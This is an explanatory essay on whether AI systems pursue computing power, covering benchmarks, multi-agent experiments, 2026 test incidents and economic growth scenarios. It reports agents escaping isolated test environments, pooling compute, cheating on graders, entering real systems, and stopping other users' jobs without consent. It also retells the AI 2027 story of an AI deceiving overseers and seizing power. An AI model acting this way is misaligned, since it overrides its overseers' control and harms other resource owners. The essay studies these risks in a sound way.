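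Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran the benchmark on 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The version that had only learned from example answers expressed instrumental reasoning on 19 of the 76 tasks (25%). The count rose to 35 (46%) early in the reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, then fell to 9 (12%) in the finished model. A preliminary test of a larger version of the model also found a decline, from 36% to 22%.

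These results contradict the prediction that more reinforcement learning means more instrumental behaviour, at least for this sort of training. They are weaker evidence about the peak, where a second grading model agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers, little better than chance, compared with 69% on average. The researchers also cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens, which may have affected the versions differently if some reasoned at greater length. Leading prompts seem to explain only a small part of the pattern. More than half of the tasks use openly harmful language, but this and two other features of the wording accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores.

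A bigger limitation of InstrumentalEval is that models only write about copying themselves to another server, with no actual server involved. ROME was also trained with reinforcement learning, but it could run code, and its problematic behavior consisted of actions. Also, none of InstrumentalEval's six categories is specifically about gathering computing power.

### Quantities that should stay steady

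An agent that covers a planet with computers never stops adding more, so it is useful to know whether language models can hold a quantity at a sensible level. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten trials of 100 steps on each of several simple tasks. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities close to their targets while both drifted at random. After every step it saw its reward, which was lower if either quantity was too high or too low.

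Both models could mostly manage a single quantity. When they had two to manage, they often started well but then pushed one far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini added 15 units in one step, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions kept raising the amount until it was adding 325 per step. The quantity finished nearly 11,000 units above its target. In another task, the model divided ten units of effort between two goals. Each extra unit of success on a goal was worth less than the one before, so the best strategy was to balance the two. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all its effort into the first goal from the eleventh step on. That goal ended at 1,076, while the second stayed at 154.

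Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models may look balanced but still lean towards maximising one thing without limit. Their data also fit a more ordinary explanation, which they consider themselves, that the models were copying the pattern of their own recent answers. A system trained to predict text would naturally continue 15, 20, 25 with 30. A system that was maximising its reward would have gone back to the target, because overshooting reduced the reward.

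The paper gives examples of failures but no overall rates. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta on the same experiments, makes the more cautious claim that the models sometimes neglected one of the two steady quantities. A hint about balance considerably improved the results on the second task, and both models are long out of date. A system that keeps ordering more electricity out of habit could still do real damage without wanting anything. It would probably be easier to stop than Minsky's machine, because repetition gives it no reason to resist.

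*SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark in which language models choose the settings for physics simulations, offers a closer parallel to the agent that endlessly rechecks its 32 paperclips. Experts who read the logs found that some models picked a resolution far finer than the result required. Some kept looking for a better solution after finding one that was good enough, although the instructions said that every attempt added to the computation used. These models wasted computing power they already had, which is a different fault from trying to obtain more.

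### Agents that share a limited supply

Greed for computing power should be easiest to see when there isn't enough for everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave groups of 4 to 16 agents a shared overnight token budget, with each agent working for a different researcher. In one scenario with four researchers, the jobs needed 288 million tokens but the budget was 100 million, so the agents had to work out which jobs mattered most. For comparison, the study also had a single agent handle all the researchers' requests.

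The teams did badly, even when their members could message one another. With Claude Opus 5, they achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for the single agent. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Much of the problem was that agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once during the night, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did.

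Some agents did take computing power from others. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. This comes closer to seizing compute than anything in the other experiments, but the motive is unclear. Runs with such interference usually ended with a higher total value than other runs of the same scenario, so at least some of it may have been sensible prioritization done without permission. A Claude model judged what counted as consent, and the researchers did not compare its judgments with human ones. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every size, which suggests that they mainly lacked an agent to set priorities.

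*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups of agents used too little of the available resources rather than too much, and attributes this largely to the agents' similarity. When all members of a group saw the same record of an earlier success, they chose the same option in all 24 trials.

Agents that all think alike can also overload a system. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the queue with automatic requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. This could happen even if each agent wanted only to get its own work done.

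Anthropic also gave three copies of a model contradictory instructions for rewriting the same program on a shared server. The agents mistook each other for saboteurs and retaliated with sabotage, and in many runs one of them locked the others out. Control of the server was an instrumental goal. In most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or was never resolved, while 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

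### Incidents in 2026

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under test in July escaped their isolated environments, pooled the computing power of separate test runs, and in some cases pursued access that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective". The same month, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, which they treated as part of an exercise. Android Authority added that one of them had tried to get money for a phone number.

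OpenAI's incident is the strongest evidence so far for instrumental convergence in deployed-scale models, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected things that would be useful for almost any task. But the company says a primary driver was cheating on the test. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, so the incident resembles the blocked route in *Instrumental Choices* on a much larger scale. Most of the agents already had the correct answer. They carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it, which is much the same reason Bostrom's paperclip agent continues after it has finished.

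The phone number incident is weaker evidence because the model was trying to get money for one small purchase. In both companies' tests, the models ran with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, so the incidents are better evidence of what such models may attempt than of how often customers will encounter this behavior.

### What would count as a general tendency

None of the controlled tests offers an agent far more computing power than its task could use. Such a test would be the most direct way to distinguish a general drive for compute from an effort to finish a job. Suppose a task needs four processors, and the agent can easily reach 400 idle ones that belong to somebody else. An agent that takes four has broken a rule to get its work done, but one that takes all 400 and keeps them after the task is over must have done so for another reason, such as habit, a mistake about how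 much it needs, or an expectation that they will be useful later.

The last of these explanations would gain support if the same model hoarded processors across unrelated tasks, took fewer when they were useless, and kept doing so when the instructions were reworded. The case for it would weaken if the amount always followed the size of the job, as with the 500 credits, or if the behaviour disappeared when the model had an approved way to report a problem. Similarly, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say of their own results that evidence of a model taking a shortcut for one task does not establish that it would do so for many different final goals.

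Tests would also have to vary the stakes. The credits in *Instrumental Choices* belonged to an imaginary team, and a model that would move 500 of them might refuse to take a hospital's servers, or might treat both as entries in a file. Researchers could test this in simulation by making the harm to the other owner increasingly obvious while keeping the benefit to the task the same. They should also give the agent a way to request more processors. An agent that kept requesting them long after it had enough would be showing a drive for compute, but it would not be seizing any as long as it accepted a refusal.

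## How fast computing is growing now and what slows it

The AI agents in these experiments took little, if any, computing power. The companies that develop such agents are acquiring far more of it, with money from customers and investors.

### Chips and money

*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI to put the number of AI chips in the world's data centres at about 20 million in mid-2026. If the number doubles roughly every nine months, it will reach 200 million by the end of 2028.

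The unit is the "H100-equivalent", the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the total rises faster than the number of physical chips. The total also depends on whether it includes chips that have been sold but not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

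The nine-month doubling time comes from chip sales. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the total stock had grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But if sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the stock's growth at 2.6-fold for the year to November 2026. Nine months is now a fair estimate of the doubling time for both sales and the stock.

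Goldman Sachs projects that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will spend about $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from roughly $400 billion in 2025 (cited in Satariano et al.). Epoch AI estimates that global capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of global GDP.

### Electricity, water and land

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. An earlier estimate was 415 TWh, or about 1.5%. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity.

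Electricity use in data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50% in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled. Electricity use grew more slowly partly because newer chips do more computing per watt and many of the chips sold late in the year had barely started running.

Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which Satariano and colleagues cite, estimates that data centres drew 64 gigawatts in 2025 and will draw four times as much by the end of 2030. At that 2030 level, they would use about 2,240 TWh over a full year, more than twice the IEA's projection.

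The water needed for cooling can be roughly estimated from the electricity figure. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, and evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. If every data centre cooled itself only by evaporation, removing the heat from 485 TWh would evaporate about 0.7 cubic kilometres of water a year, compared with the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water that people withdraw. The estimate leaves out the water that power stations use, and many data centres evaporate much less. Local demand can still be large, since a one-gigawatt site cooled only by evaporation would need about 36 million litres a day, as much as 240,000 people use at home if each uses 150 litres.

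The buildings take up little land because AI hardware is so dense. The IEA expects that by 2027 a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Supplying the electricity can take far more space. Solar farms averaging 10 watts per square metre would have to cover about 5,500 square kilometres to produce all 485 TWh, which is roughly twice the area of Luxembourg and 0.004% of the world's land.

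### Six doublings

If data centres start at 1.5% of the world's electricity, six doublings would bring their use to 96% of what power stations produce today. At one doubling every three years, this would take 18 years. The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, but starting from the newer figure of 1.7% would barely change it.

| Assumed growth in data-centre electricity | Doubling time | Years from 2025 until data centres use 28,600 TWh |
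|---|---|---|
| 14% a year, the average in the IEA's projection to 2030 | 5.2 years | 30 |
| 17% a year, the growth in 2025 | 4.4 years | 26 |
| 26% a year | 3 years | 18 |
| 50% a year, the growth of AI-focused data centres in 2025 | 1.7 years | 10 |
| 152% a year, the growth of AI chip sales | 9 months | 4 |

The last row shows an easy mistake to make in such a calculation, which is to treat computing power as if it were electricity. This gives the wrong result that data centres will use all of today's electricity supply by 2030.

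The other rows are also flawed, partly because world electricity use is growing too. The IEA forecasts increases of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. If supply grows by 3.5% a year, data centres that double their electricity use every three years would take 21 years to match the world's supply. At the growth rate the IEA projects for data centres, they would take 41 years.

The last doubling is also much harder than the first. It would add 14,300 TWh in three years, or almost 4,800 a year, while the world's electricity use for all purposes is currently growing by about 1,050 a year. Satariano and colleagues report industry estimates that a gigawatt of advanced data centre costs $40 billion to $60 billion. Using 28,600 TWh a year means running about 3,300 gigawatts around the clock. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost more than $160 trillion, well over a year of the world's total output,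 without counting the power stations or the replacement of worn-out chips.

Growth usually slows when a necessary input runs short or when customers have enough. Growth in chip sales has already slowed once, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

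Some growth trends take a long time to slow, however. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or more than a billionfold over 15 years. A prediction in 2015 that this growth would soon end would have been wrong for at least a decade. But training started with very little compute, so it could grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips and money.

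Growth of that kind has a limit, as Epoch AI shows with an example. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their supply every year, while the world's total triples. After five years they would have more than 80% of it, and could then hardly grow faster than the industry as a whole. To quadruple its compute every year, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending each year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $128 trillion in 2034, more than the world's current annual output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

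### Chip production

After etching an AI processor's circuits onto silicon, manufacturers surround it with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy, and join the pieces in a difficult step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies memory and packaging, rather than the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks of 2025. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

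Some producers can still expand quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents. It needed only about 65% more chips to do this, because the newer ones were more powerful. Better designs can therefore make up for part of a shortage, but not all of it. The hourly price of renting a graphics processor rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

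### Grid connections

A developer can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years. A transmission line takes four to eight years, and waits for grid components have doubled, according to Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026).

Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait by burning gas on site. They need spare generators because demand swings sharply and a turbine may fail. The IEA calculates that a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the turbines are now scarce as well. Only about a fifth of these gas projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants to power data centres by 2030, which would help but would not replace the grid.

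### Finance

For years the big technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or run down their savings, so construction would depend on what lenders expect AI to earn.

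Evidence of customer demand is mixed. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, although the company says it is growing rapidly. OpenAI had planned to expand from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the new capacity would cost OpenAI or others $400 billion to $600 billion, eight to twelve times its annualised revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In August, an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading AI companies.

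Two flat months at one company are weak evidence of a general slowdown. Still, a loss of funding could probably slow the growth of computing faster than any other constraint. A shortage of memory or electrical transformers only delays the next data centre, whereas a loss of investor confidence can stop dozens of projects within weeks. The economist Philippe Aghion, interviewed by Satariano and colleagues, expects a bubble like those that accompanied earlier technological revolutions. The railways and the internet both survived crashes that ruined many of their investors, so a crash in AI might interrupt the growth of computing without ending it.

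### Local opposition

Data centres are a small part of world electricity use but a large part of its growth in some places. They accounted for half of the growth in American demand in 2025, according to Paraskova's *Data centers drove half of U.S. power demand growth in 2025* (2026). Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings still contributed more to growth worldwide.

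Residents of many American communities have protested against data centers, mostly over electricity prices, water and the environment. The fear about prices is justified in some places, because a large new customer can force a utility that is already short of power to build plants and lines that everyone pays for. The same customer can lower prices on a grid with spare capacity by helping to pay the grid's fixed costs. The IEA says developers often ask for larger connections than they use at first, which makes it hard for a utility to know how much to build.

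Opposition to data centres mainly affects where they are built. A developer who is refused in one county can try another, and a ban in one country leaves others open. Opposition can slow the overall growth of computing only if refusals become common enough that good sites run out, or if opponents persuade national governments to restrict construction.

### Plenty of power, few chips

China generates about 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, so it would be well ahead in computing power if that depended mainly on energy. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite pictures, worked out how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's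 chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

Four buildings at the Horinger data centre can supply 286 megawatts to their computers, and three of them are already running. They hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000). The main type is the Ascend 910C, and by August Horinger had taken about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had ever sold. Even so, it has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

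Efficiency accounts for part of the gap. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. With the same amount of electricity, a site full of Huawei's chips would therefore have about 40% of the computing power of one full of Nvidia's. The rest of the gap is due to scale, and American export controls make it hard for Huawei to close. Its worst shortage is of memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

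The comparison covers just two sites, and the true figure for Horinger could plausibly be anywhere from less than half the estimate to about 1.7 times the estimate. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. An AI agent that seized power stations would face the same difficulty as Huawei. It would have too few advanced chips to use much of the electricity, unless it could also make or capture enough of them.

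### Cheaper answers and total use

As the amount of hardware grows, each task needs less of it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

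Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, slowing to 32% after two years. Part of the fall may come from companies losing the chance to charge a premium once competitors catch up. A reader of the article also suggested that investors are subsidising the prices. A 13-fold drop in price therefore does not mean a 13-fold drop in the computing or energy required, though the IEA finds that energy per AI task has also been falling at least tenfold a year.

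Such efficiency gains can still increase total electricity use if demand for computing grows faster than efficiency. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines had increased total coal use, because they made coal power cheaper and people found more uses for it. If each computing task takes a tenth of the energy, total use halves when people run five times as many tasks and doubles when they run 20 times as many.

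The figures for 2025 look more like the second case. Energy per task fell about tenfold, but AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, so the amount of work, measured in tasks of constant difficulty, must have grown about 15-fold. The main AI providers reported only three times as many active users. Most of the remaining growth probably came from heavier use, since the IEA says that generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in prices. A fixed level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while running the newest models became 3 to 18 times more expensive.

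This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase. Models also became more capable, and people might have used them much more even at the old price. For now, shortages may matter more than either. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When every available chip is busy, a more efficient model produces more answers from the same electricity. Over several years, though, revenue from those extra answers pays for more data centres, so efficiency has more likely raised total use than lowered it.

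Demand for some uses of AI reaches a limit. Answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now, and cutting the energy per search to a tenth would not make people search ten times as often. Agents are different because they can work without anyone reading their output while they do it.

The same distinction applies to Minsky's machine. Suppose a proof would take 1,000 years with today's computers and methods. If methods improved 13-fold a year, the same computers could finish it in less than six months if they started three years from now. An agent that only wanted the proof would then have much less reason to build anything. An agent that always wanted another check would get more checks from every machine, and might want more machines for that reason.

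### What present growth says about the scenario

People are building more computing capacity today because customers pay for what the machines do and investors expect those customers to pay more. The expansion is therefore not evidence that AI systems want computing power. If investors' expectations collapse, the orders for new machines stop. An industry that could build its own machines and sell mainly to other machines might not be limited in this way.

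The expansion makes one version of the scenario easier, the one in which an agent takes over data centres that companies have already built. But construction is slow, even with spending of almost $1 trillion a year. The IEA projects that data centres will take about five years to double their electricity use. An agent limited to that speed of expansion would save time by building first only if its job would take more than about seven years on its existing machines.

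Computing is already harming some people, without any runaway AI. Cottier and Bye saw in satellite images that villages at Horinger had disappeared to make way for data centres. The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2% of the world electricity sector's emissions. Governments and companies can address such harms through planning rules, electricity tariffs and compensation, and the case for doing so does not depend on anyone building a machine like Minsky's.

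## How automated production could expand computing without anyone intending it

Some writers expect machines to take over building chip factories and power stations, and a few expect machines to replace human customers too. Computing could then keep expanding at the expense of everything else, even if no person or machine chose that as a goal.

### From earnings to more computers

A simple version of the loop already exists. A company runs AI models on its computers, sells the work they do, and spends the proceeds on more computers, which can do more work. It also uses some of its computers for research. If that research doubles the work each chip can do, the company gains about as much as it would from doubling its chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model with an online simulator, links these steps. Users choose assumptions about technology and people's preferences, and the model calculates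 how much the economy invests, how it divides its computing between training new AI models and running existing ones, and how much work it automates.

Suppose a company buys servers for $1 million each, each server earns $600,000 a year after running costs, and a quarter of the servers wear out each year. If the company spends all its earnings on servers, the number it owns grows by 35% a year. If earnings drop to $250,000 per server, it can only replace the ones that wear out. The real industry is growing faster than its earnings alone would allow, because investors add money in the hope of larger earnings later.

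The loop still needs people as customers, investors and workers, and any of these groups could bring the growth to a halt.

### Robots that build robots

Factories need workers, who can't be manufactured the way machines can. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, would remove this limit. An AI that could do every desk job could also control a robot, and a robot needs roughly the same kinds of parts as a car. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Robots could then build chip factories, power stations, mines and more robots.

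The robots might not need very many computers to control them. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder assumes that one server with eight H100 chips can replace about 130 workers. At that rate, replacing the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers would take about 220 million H100s, a number the industry would reach around the end of 2028 at its present pace. The 220 million estimate is very uncertain because it depends on the human brain's computing power, for which plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

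Researchers at Forethought call this kind of growth an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots run factories that can reproduce themselves, and finally machines assemble products with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week, which would mean thousandfold growth in ten weeks. No existing industry grows nearly that fast, so the estimates for robot factories are much better supported.

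### The growth equation

One line of arithmetic describes how fast such an economy grows:

growth rate = share reinvested × output per unit of capital − wear

Capital means all the robots, factories, mines and power stations. Suppose a set of these produces enough in a year to make a complete copy of itself. The table shows its size after ten years, counting its starting size as 1.

| Share of output reinvested | Capital that wears out each year | Growth a year | Size after ten years |
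|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 100% | 1,024 |
| All | 10% | 90% | 613 |
| Half | 10% | 40% | 29 |
| A tenth | 10% | 0% | 1 |

Today's economy is much closer to the bottom row. Binder writes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Reinvesting more would achieve little now because there would be nobody to operate the extra machines. Reinvesting much more becomes worthwhile once machines can operate other machines.

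To estimate the result, Binder used US government tables for 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder assumed that robots and computers replace all workers, that every industry otherwise keeps its present methods, and that the economy reinvests everything. After allowing for poorer ores, more expensive energy and construction delays, Binder found that output doubles every 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought reached a similar figure in 2025. If people consume part of the output, the doubling time in Binder's illustration rises to between 1.2 and 2.2 years.

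The fastest-growing economy in these calculations makes nothing for people. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* explains that consumer goods drop out because no factory needs them as inputs. A mining company that used robots would also save the money it now spends on lunch for its miners.

These calculations concern what is physically possible under the stated assumptions. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows such an explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables describe what steelworks buy and can't show whether AI will learn to run a steelworks or be allowed to.

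### One slow input

An economy that needs many inputs in fixed proportions can grow no faster than its slowest-growing input. Suppose every data centre needs one load of chips and one power station, and the number of power stations can double every year while chip production can grow by only 20%. After ten years there could be 1,024 times as many power stations but only 6.2 times as many loads of chips, and therefore only 6.2 times as many data centres. Investors who foresaw this would stop building surplus power stations, and the whole system would settle at 20% growth a year.

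Human labour could be such an input even after AI has taken over most jobs. Binder considers an economy where people still have to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. If output doubled every year, this would take a little over four years. After that, output would grow only as fast as the workforce, unless someone had automated the last task by then. The 20-fold figure holds only if the freed workers can do the remaining task, which is doubtful if that task is adjusting the equipment in a chip factory.

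Engineers can often get around a scarce material. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times today's size, mining a tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much equipment, because the best ores would be gone. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Oil is harder to replace. Expanding the economy fourfold would largely exhaust oil reserves, and an economy that ran on solar and nuclear power instead would double in closer to two years than one.

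Energy is also the slowest major sector to expand at first. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition from today's American economy, which has too many shops and too few machine-tool makers for rapid growth. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months, but energy production takes about four years to double and roughly two more to double again.

Advanced chips may be the weakest point in the estimates. A reader of Part 1 argued that chipmaking is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to deliver, that extra spending might not speed it up enough. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them, but conceded that a bottleneck may be hidden in the statistics for a larger industry. Huawei's shortage of memory, despite China's plentiful electricity, is a reason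 to favor the reader's view for the near future. Such a shortage would limit computing first and eventually robots too, since they need chips to control them.

### Growth that nobody chose

Suppose two countries have automated economies of equal size that would grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, doubling about every ten months, if they reinvested everything. One reinvests everything, while the other consumes half of what it could have added to its capital. Binder points out that after two years the country that saves will produce about twice as much as the one that spends, and after ten years 55 times as much.

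People in the country that spends would not be poor, because their own production would also have grown 55-fold. But their country's share of the combined economy would have fallen from half to less than 2%, and its neighbour could build far more weapons. A government that foresaw this might save more, and its neighbour would have the same reason to keep saving, even if neither wanted a world full of factories. Companies competing for customers face a similar choice, although their investors can usually stop competing without fearing an invasion.

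If most people refuse to invest in automated production but do nothing to stop those who do, they may only delay the outcome. Binder also models a group of investors who put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated sector each year, while that sector reinvests everything it makes. The automated sector matches the rest of the economy in about five years if the investors divert 13% of output, and in about twelve years if they divert 0.1%.

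In his 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagines where this might lead, using the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent buys the car to drive a child to football practice. The company then replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, because each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy keeps growing by every usual measure, but no person wants anything it makes.

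In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a related outcome, a society with highly advanced technology and nobody there to benefit, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Competition in this society has favoured machines that work without having any experiences, so it contains no being whose welfare matters. In Alexander's economy, some machines might still have lives worth living, even though the human customers are gone. Bostrom's scenario is more speculative because nobody knows whether experience makes a mind less productive.

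### How people could lose their influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might fail to stop such a drift. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of output and pay for work around 60%. The economy mostly produces what people want because people have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work, people lose their wages. Shareholding, welfare payments or a basic income could replace that income, but those depend on property law and politics rather than on anyone's need for workers.

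Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to increase reliance on AI and weaken human influence. Firms that insist on human approval for each decision will be slower than firms that don't. Governments tax and regulate human labour heavily and AI labour hardly at all. Students and employers will stop investing in skills that a machine may soon have, which makes the machines more necessary. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can use their wealth to influence its laws.

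In a milder version of the outcome, people live comfortably but their share of the economy shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues write that almost all economic activity might eventually go into AI operations, "such as building vast computing infrastructure", and calculations that people could not understand. In a harsher version, people can no longer afford necessities because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

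Both versions could happen in the same economy. Suppose that output grows a thousandfold while people's share of all spending falls from 80% to 1%. People could then buy about 12 times as many manufactured goods as before, but the amount of land would be the same. If people and automated firms spent the same fraction of their budgets on land, people would end up with 1% of it, an area equal to about 3% of what farmers use now. People could spend more of their income on land, and those who already own some could refuse to sell, but tenants would be in serious trouble.

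*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That is a substantial assumption, because mass unemployment could cause a financial crash that stops data centre construction, or bring to power a government that bans the machines while people can still enforce a ban. Kulveit and colleagues reply to part of this by describing how control over the economy, culture and the state would weaken together. Their mechanism is plausible, but they don't estimate its speed, and the outcome may depend on whether voters notice they are losing influence before it is gone.

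### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, turns these ideas into a story with specific dates. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-4 that shows signs of pursuing its own aims. In the "race" ending, a committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is only months behind. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to gather power and resources so that the world is safe for Agent-4.

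In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual rules do not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and displaced workers move there for high pay and take instructions from the AI through phones and glasses. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year, and trade with the ordinary economy makes it grow faster.

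The two countries sign a peace deal in 2029 and hand control to a joint AI, but it serves the aims of the AIs that designed it. By early 2030 factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI gets permission to expand elsewhere and for three months builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then, because people are in the way, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons. By 2035 data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth.

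Much of the expansion in this story requires no malicious intent. The generals want security, the investors want returns and the workers want wages, and those motives would fill the zones with factories even if Agent-5 were harmless. The AI's own aims explain why nobody shuts the zones down and why people die. The laboratories on the final planet are also more than a means to other goals, because they satisfy Agent-4's drive to do research.

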